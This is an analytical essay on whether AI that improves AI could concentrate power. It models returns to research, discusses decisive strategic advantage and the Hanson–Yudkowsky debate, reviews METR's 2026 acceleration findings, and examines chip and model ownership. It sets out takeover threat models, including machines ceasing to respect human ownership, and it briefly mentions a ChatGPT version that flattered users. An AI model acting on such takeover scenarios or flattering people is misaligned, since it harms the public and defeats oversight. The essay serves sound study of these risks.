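Ten years later Hanson published his own forecast, which was nearly as dramatic as Vinge's. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected human-level machine intelligence to change the economy more than farming or industry had. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he wrote that if the next transition followed the pattern of those two, the world economy would grow 60 to 250 times faster, doubling every week to every month instead of every 15 years. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.) He was extrapolating from only two earlier transitions, and he later remarked that the published opening was bolder than his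 last draft.

He did not expect machines to take power from their owners. In an extract reproduced in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), he wrote that most income would no longer come from human labour, while the owners of land and of businesses that build or supply machines would grow rich at a fabulous rate. According to *What the Future Holds*, a summary of his views by the economist Bryan Caplan, wages would fall to subsistence for people and machines alike, but people would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

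Many people own very little, though, and Hanson's comfortable outcome requires them to acquire a share or be given one. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* argues that workers without a stake would become serfs of the robots' owners. Hanson's forecast also requires property rights to survive. Very capable machines would have to keep respecting human ownership, and so would the governments that enforce it. Vinge doubted that the machines would, and Drexler's argument gives reasons to doubt that governments would.

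Hanson and Vinge disagree partly about speed. Drexler's self-sufficient state and Vinge's shrinking elite both belong to a period in which machines do most of the work but remain under human control. If that period lasts for decades, the owners have time to turn their machines into wealth, armies and laws, but if it lasts a month, it hardly matters who owned the first machine. So Hanson's reasons for doubting a sudden runaway are also reasons to think that ownership will matter.

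## Would AI that improves AI turn a small lead into dominance?

Vinge and Hanson argued about the speed of self-improvement mostly from intuition and analogy. Researchers have since tried to reduce the question to one number, which measures how much AI software improves when developers put more research into it. Once machines do the research, progress speeds up if the number is above one and slows down if it is below one. The number also affects who gains power, because a company's lead of a few months over its rivals is a small advantage when progress is slow but could be an enormous one when progress is fast.

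### The returns to research

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let K be cumulative research, all the effort that has gone into the software so far. The returns to research, r, link the two:

S = K^r

Each time research (K) doubles, software efficiency (S) doubles r times. If r = 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient. If r = 0.5, making the software twice as efficient takes four times the research.

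Suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to S, and so does the speed at which research accumulates:

dK/dt = cS = cK^r

Here c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. The time K takes to grow by a given factor is proportional to K divided by its speed of growth, which is K^(1−r)/c. S doubles when K grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(−(r−1)/r) times as long as the last one.

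With r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89, so if the first doubling takes 12 weeks, the next takes 10.7. With r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, and the second doubling takes about 16 weeks. The differences build up quickly:

| r | First doubling | Doubling time after ten doublings | Total time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 75 weeks |
| 1.0 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 120 weeks |
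| 0.7 | 12 weeks | 234 weeks | 642 weeks |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes under a year and a half in the top row and more than twelve years in the bottom row. With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Here that time is 110 weeks.

### Estimates on both sides of one

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of software. It also cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the one before if r were 0.4, and about 40% less time if r were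 3.6. Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that software research alone would keep accelerating.

A newer estimate is even closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

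Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. In his model, people still perform the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks slow the rest of the research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then also requires the share of tasks that only people can do to fall fast enough. He estimated the speed of that fall from the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. His estimate is 3.45, where anything above one is fast enough, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

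When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends heavily on the speed of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published measurements of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

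So the central estimates are slightly above one, and a modest error in either growth rate would put them below one. Good was too confident when he wrote "unquestionably", but nobody has shown that he was wrong.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other. If software efficiency doubles every year, the leader's software is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as efficient as the follower's, a difference customers might not notice. If efficiency doubles every month, the leader's software is 2^3, or 8, times as efficient, even though the follower is still only three months behind and the leader has done nothing to hold it back. In the slowing case, where a doubling eventually takes 234 weeks, a three-month lead makes the leader's software only about 4% more efficient.

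Even an eightfold lead may not be decisive. Forethought equates a trillionfold increase in effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency) with about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each jump therefore takes about a thousandfold increase, and an eightfold lead is less than a third of a jump. A three-month lead would be worth a whole jump only if efficiency doubled about every nine days. But the leader could also run eight times as many copies on the same chips.

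A company with more chips can gain a software lead over a rival that starts level with it. In the returns model, a company with twice the compute makes the same software improvements in half the time. Suppose two companies start with identical software and r is 1.2, but the first doubling of software efficiency takes one company 12 weeks and the other 24. After 75 weeks, the company with more compute has completed ten doublings and its rival fewer than four, so the first company's software is about 80 times as efficient as its rival's.

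These calculations assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, a follower that steals the leader's model weights catches up on software in a day. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them. A rival can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, or see from a new product which approach works and skip the failed experiments. A leak also helps a follower more when progress is fast, because three months of the leader's work then contain more improvement.

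Leaders know this and can keep more to themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks it knows things that would help its rivals and that they don't yet know.

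If the leader's software approaches some limit, a follower three months behind will reach the same limit three months later, closing the gap even without leaks. A software lead is therefore temporary unless its owner uses it in time to gain something that lasts, such as more chips or a way to stop the follower.

### Software, chips and factories

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate the three kinds of work in that order. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have full access to their own workflows and data. Chip research comes next because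 it relies on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots.

The loops add up to three types of intelligence explosion:

| Type | Loops needed | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
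| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | The same owners, plus the chip supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full stack | All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold | Many owners of industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

The probabilities assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because the physical loops have better returns. Each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar. In production, if robots can build everything needed to make robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials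 could slow this down, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

A software explosion would be the fastest kind and would need the fewest people's consent. A company with enough chips could go through one without signing a new contract, and Forethought thinks power could end up with a single company if the explosion is large enough. In a full-stack explosion, the same company would depend on mines, power stations, builders and foreign suppliers, any of whom could refuse or bargain for a share. However, power spread over more countries and industries may still be held by few people. Forethought suspects that authoritarian states would have an advantage in a full-stack explosion because they can expand industry quickly.

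The types can also follow one another. In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold within a short time, then stalls until better chips and new factories are available. This would give followers time to catch up. In its rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build and refit factories much faster. The company with the software lead could then extend that lead to hardware before anyone caught up.

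### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a very high standard for dominance in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, which the richest company in history could fall far short of.

Bostrom compared the usual gap between competitors with how long machine intelligence might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the runner-up has typically been a few months to a few years behind. If the transition took hours or days, the leader would probably finish before the runner-up started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. A transition of months or years could produce either outcome. In the calculation with the three-month lead, the ratio likewise depends on how many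 doublings fit into the gap.

An advantage of this kind would lead to dominance only if its owner used it. The United States did not conquer the world while it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom listed reasons why a human organisation might hold back, including doubt about whether the attempt would succeed, disagreement within the organisation and the losses a takeover would involve. Capable AI would weaken some of these reasons, because its owner could plan with more confidence and would have fewer colleagues to persuade if machines did most of the work.

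The people who run AI companies take the possibility seriously. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in an essay on export controls that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His reasoning was that AI systems could help make more intelligent ones.

In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single project could get so far ahead. Yudkowsky expected one project to find the right insights and build a machine that would improve itself and soon outdo everyone else combined. He compared the process with a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one other on average, but grows without limit if it sets off slightly more. He also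 pointed to human brains, which are built much like those of chimpanzees but have given people vastly more power.

Hanson expected growth to be spread widely. Farming and industry had each transformed the world economy without any single village or firm taking it over. He thought intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which different people discover and which then spread through sales, copying and leaks. To dominate, a project that didn't share its advances would have to improve faster than all the others that traded with one another. The two men disagreed, in effect, about how much a project can achieve on its own.

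Events have so far favoured Hanson's view of how AI would develop. Frontier models have needed enormous investment and a worldwide supply chain, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability. But research is now becoming more local to individual companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration is visible only when these models are included. If a company uses its best model to build the next one and sells neither, outsiders have little to copy.

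### Do experiments hold back the researchers?

AI systems that do research would need compute both to think of ideas and to test them. If an idea can be tested only in a training run nearly as large as those used for the largest models, a billion such systems sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu examined whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion, using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. If the elasticity is above one, clever researchers can make up for the shortage, and an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, the shortage eventually limits progress, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible.

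Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In a model that counts total research compute, the data imply an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. But frontier models also grew, which made each full-size experiment more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

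Neither figure deserves much confidence. They come from 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that this model's result in particular could be badly wrong. The first model has a different weakness. Allowing for the size of frontier models changed its result, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

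Physical work and equipment could also slow progress without imposing a hard limit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought gives thinking a 70% weight in research and physical work and equipment a 30% weight, because pay makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. A thousandfold increase in thinking alone would then raise total research input only about 126-fold (1,000^0.7), and progress would accelerate only if r were above 1.43, rather than 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, 1.2, is for thinking alone, so it already makes some allowance for this physical constraint. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

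More capable researchers might also need fewer large experiments, by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. If so, the bottleneck would ease as AI improved. But a bottleneck would not necessarily make power more equal. When experiments are scarce, the company with the most chips can run the most of them, and a rival can't make up for that with good ideas.

### Harder ideas

Like Hanson, the philosopher David Thorstad expects improvements to get harder. His main evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling at a steady pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are deleting repeated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount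 of data.

Diminishing returns slow research, but they don't by themselves rule out an explosion, because r already accounts for them. An 18-fold rise in research effort is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same four decades. That fits Forethought's figure of roughly five doublings in density per doubling of research. So r was still far above one even though chip ideas became much harder to find.

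Thorstad's argument is stronger as a claim about the future. The measured r is an average over years when the software was far from any limit, and it may not stay constant for ten or twenty more doublings. If r is barely above one today, even a slight fall would end the acceleration. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. If that pattern holds, a machine with eight times the effective compute would be only somewhat better at its work.

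### Is intelligence the same as power?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that intelligence alone does not confer political power. The most intelligent people in a country rarely govern it. Rulers depend on other people's support, which a brilliant adviser may lack. A company with a superhuman model would still have to obtain land, electricity and permits from a government that could use the police against it.

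This is a good objection to the idea that a clever enough machine automatically wins, but it is weaker against a large workforce of machines. Millions of competent copies could do the mental work of running a factory, writing a million programs and monitoring a continent's communications, which is too much for one genius. Patel himself stressed, in an essay on fully automated firms, that the ability to copy and merge AIs would matter more than their raw intelligence. European states conquered much of the world with better ships, guns and administration, although their people were no more intelligent than the people they conquered.

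Turning such a workforce into power takes time, so it matters how long the lead lasts. Sales and persuasion can start at once, but new weapons need factories. A software lead of a few months may therefore make its owner very rich but still vulnerable to a state, unless the AI can influence or replace the people who act for the state.

### Measurements from 2026

METR's recent assessment first made it possible to check these models against research in which AI did much of the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that on well-specified tasks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95%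 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, although other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. One possible factor is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that these models have improved two to three times as fast as others. But METR's comparison period already includes about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't easily account for a further doubling.

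Anthropic has also measured how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026. The share had been below 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully on its own. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself rated how automated they were. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the method as a way to show outsiders how far AI is building its own successor.

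The work still left to humans includes deciding what to try next, and AI is improving at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure:

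1. Capabilities depend on software and on training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to be worth the square of that, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.

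Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress. Their progress is already limited by the need to run experiments and by new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times as fast, which is close to the tenfold speed-up in her calculation.

Few people expected even that. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20.5% to a threefold acceleration, and experienced forecasters gave 18%, even assuming that AI would outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects.

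METR's result doesn't show whether r is above one. Forethought predicts a speed-up whenever AI takes over work from people, whatever the returns are, and r determines what happens afterwards. If returns are low, the doubled pace will fade once there is little left to automate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra thinks the effect could compound very rapidly. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Todd's projection uses only a few months of data, from a period when Claude took over the tasks easiest to automate.

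The assessment also compares Anthropic only with its own past. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR offers two more mundane explanations: the index may have understated the company's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Even if every leading company has sped up equally, a lead of the same length now represents more progress. At twice the pace, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

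## Who owns advanced AI now, and will competition spread it?

A company that leads in AI research can do more with its lead if few others own the chips and models that the research needs. In late 2026, ownership of chips is much more concentrated than ownership of models. Several developers compete fiercely to sell frontier models, and models that anyone can download are a few months behind. But five American companies own most of the chips that all these models run on, and making those chips depends on a handful of suppliers, some with almost no competitors.

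### From lithography machines to frontier models

Advanced AI depends on a chain of industries. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. Foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies have designed, and memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent them to developers, who train and run models on them.

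| Layer | Leading owners | Position | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Only seller of the most advanced machines | Netherlands |
| Chip making | TSMC | Makes nearly all leading AI chips | Taiwan |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Make nearly all the specialised memory for AI chips | South Korea (the first two), US |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with Google second | Nvidia had about 98% of data-centre graphics chips in early 2024 | US |
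| Data centres and cloud | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | US |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The three highest-scoring developers in October 2026 | US |

ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which foundries need to make the most advanced chips efficiently. TSMC uses them to make chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of its competitors usually still depends on TSMC.

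Chip design has become less concentrated. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a study of the AI market, the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra cite a bank's estimate of Nvidia's 98% share. That figure leaves out the chips Google designs for itself, which are not graphics chips. By the end of 2025, Google's own chips provided computing power equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google is now a serious competitor to Nvidia, but both are among the world's largest companies.

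The best models are close in capability. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the top than it had been since February.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Five companies, known as hyperscalers after the size of their data centres, own most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Nvidia's accounts show that its sales are also concentrated. Four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

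Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had fallen. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, and one estimate puts it at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions of chips.

These figures are based on the owner's nationality, but an American company may put its data centres in another country. The location of the chips is harder to establish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) mapped large AI computing clusters by country but covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, because companies report unevenly.

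Most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies their main suppliers:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
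| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, or systems such as the one that chooses what people see on Instagram. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a combined 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

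To grow that fast, developers have to sign enormous contracts. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing revealed plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The November version shows that the company has committed to pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

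The $276.2 billion is more than four years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it had reached by August 2026, and the company has to pay it even if sales disappoint. The cloud companies are also at risk, because they are paid only as they deliver the capacity, and a bankrupt customer would pay for little of it. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit from its success while developing models that compete with it.

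### When one firm is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for two firms that would produce Q₁ and Q₂ is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call such costs subadditive. They often arise when a firm pays a high fixed cost once and a low marginal cost for each further unit. AI models fit this pattern because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap.

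Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $1 per unit of work, and customers want 2 billion units. One firm can supply them all for $3 billion, or $1.50 a unit. If two firms each train a similar model and supply half the market, each spends $2 billion, and the total rises to $4 billion because both have to pay for training.

Two such firms may not both survive. If their models are interchangeable, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which pushes the price down toward $1, the cost of running the model. At that price, neither recovers the $1 billion it spent on training. Eventually one runs out of money, and the survivor can raise its price.

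The condition can also hold but matter little. If customers wanted 20 billion units, one firm would spend $21 billion and two would spend $22 billion, so duplication would add less than 5%. How much the condition matters depends on the size of the fixed cost relative to the market.

The market for AI and the cost of staying at the frontier are both growing quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier systems has roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. If staying at the frontier costs each firm $1 billion a year, the market can support up to 12 firms. After two years of tripling, it costs each firm $9 billion, and the market can support only one unless customers have started to pay more.

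So far, they have. Anthropic's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the cost of competing or the expected profits would grow faster. If revenue growth slows while training costs keep rising, the weaker developers will struggle to cover those costs.

One model can also serve many industries. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday or give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over all these uses, while a specialised competitor has to recover its costs from a single use.

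### Data, habit and vertical integration

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, such as social networks and online marketplaces. Those markets also began with many entrants that competed fiercely and lost money. Most eventually gave up, leaving one or a few survivors to earn monopoly profits, a process economists call tipping.

The comparison is only partly convincing. People join a social network because other people are on it, but ChatGPT is not much more useful to one person because a neighbour also uses it. Data has a weaker effect. A popular model collects more conversations, which its developer can use to improve it and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even help firms that are behind, if each extra piece of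 data is worth sufficiently less than the last. Habit may matter more than data, because a competitor has to persuade people to leave a product they already know.

Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, is a more serious concern. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and puts them into its search engine and email. It can also train them on material from YouTube. An integrated company may produce more cheaply because its divisions don't each add a profit margin. But it can refuse to sell competitors the chips, data or access to customers that they need.

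In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to "strangle" the company, since Microsoft was also developing its own models. That has not happened. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon as well, and Anthropic rents an entire data centre from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. Chip owners are evidently willing to rent to competitors, but at a high price. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, and the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

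A choice of five cloud companies protects a developer against any one of them, but it doesn't help if none of them wants to supply that developer or if a larger competitor makes an offer the developer can't match. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that customers can have several models to choose from even when all of those models depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

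### Price competition at the frontier

The strongest evidence against a rapid move to monopoly comes from Vipra and Korinek, who had themselves warned of one. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they found a "strong tendency" towards concentration among the most capable models and expected intense competition only among less capable ones. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models.

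Fourteen months later they described a different market. Sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. One popular ranking has people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3% chance of winning a comparison against Google's, and a 57.7% chance against Anthropic's, which was in fourth place. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

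Prices had also collapsed, with OpenAI cutting the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra reported that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compared this to Bertrand competition, a textbook model in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until nobody makes a profit.

This is good for customers, but it is weak evidence about the long run. In the example with two identical models, ruinously low prices drove one firm out, and the early digital platforms also lost money before their markets tipped. Some small developers have already given up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of one, Inflection AI, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in that deal and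 in similar ones by Amazon and Google.

The market did not tip in the two years after their second study. Three companies were still within reach of first place in October 2026. But they are much richer than the competitors of 2024 were, and a newcomer would need far more money than xAI did.

### The case that competition will last

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think the fear of monopoly is mistaken. They argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that training costs are small compared with the market, competitors can copy the leading models cheaply, and user data no longer decides who wins.

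GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, whereas serving ChatGPT's users may cost about $5 billion a year. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Training is a minor expense on these figures, but a developer also has to pay for the research and failed experiments that lead to a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving customers. The example with 2 billion units has the same split, and there a single firm would save a quarter of the total cost.

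Goldstein and Salib also point out that high fixed costs don't always produce a monopoly. When a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first could. This comparison suits data centres better than models. A developer that needs more capacity can run its existing model on more chips without training it again, but a new competitor has to train a model before serving anyone.

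Their argument about followers is stronger. They say that a company willing to wait about six months can train a model as good as the world's best for far less money. Their main example is V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in late 2024. It was much better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

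The example doesn't quite support their argument, because V3 appeared about 21 months after GPT-4. V3 came out much closer to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it nearly matched, but they give no training cost for GPT-4o. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $590 million six months later, and it would take more than two years for the cost to fall to a tenth of the original.

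Most of the saving must therefore come from elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib's other explanation is that performance rises very slowly with training compute, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader then loses only a little quality. Followers can also learn from what the leader has already tried, which saves them the cost of failed experiments. Either way, followers stay close to the leader but slightly behind it, and they depend on it to go first.

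Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now that developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. The scarce resource is then good problems and practice environments, which engineers build, rather than millions of users' conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as happened with a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that flattered people. They concede that data from people might become important again if models have to learn physical jobs, such as an electrician's, by watching and directing someone at work.

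This makes it less likely that the most popular product wins automatically, since a developer with few users can catch up more easily than before. But that developer still needs chips, which may become more important because a model that learns by practising needs compute for every attempt. Korinek and Vipra had already noted that artificially generated training data in effect replaces data with compute.

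Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that some market power is useful. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to make them try but not so much that they can't profit from success. The AI market may be close to that point, with about four developers at the frontier and others a few months behind. The leaders briefly earn high profits, then have to produce something new. This is a reason not to regulate AI prices the way electricity prices are regulated. But the argument is about prices and product quality, and has little bearing on what the owners could do with their power outside the market.

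Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy that reaches $672 trillion in 2045, with four AI companies that each have annual revenue of $10 trillion, about 15 times what Walmart earns now. Competition keeps their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. Goldstein and Salib think this world might have less wealth inequality than today's, yet they describe the companies as "immensely powerful". Together, the four would do about 6% of all the work in the world economy, and thin profit margins would not make a government or an army that relied on one of them much safer.

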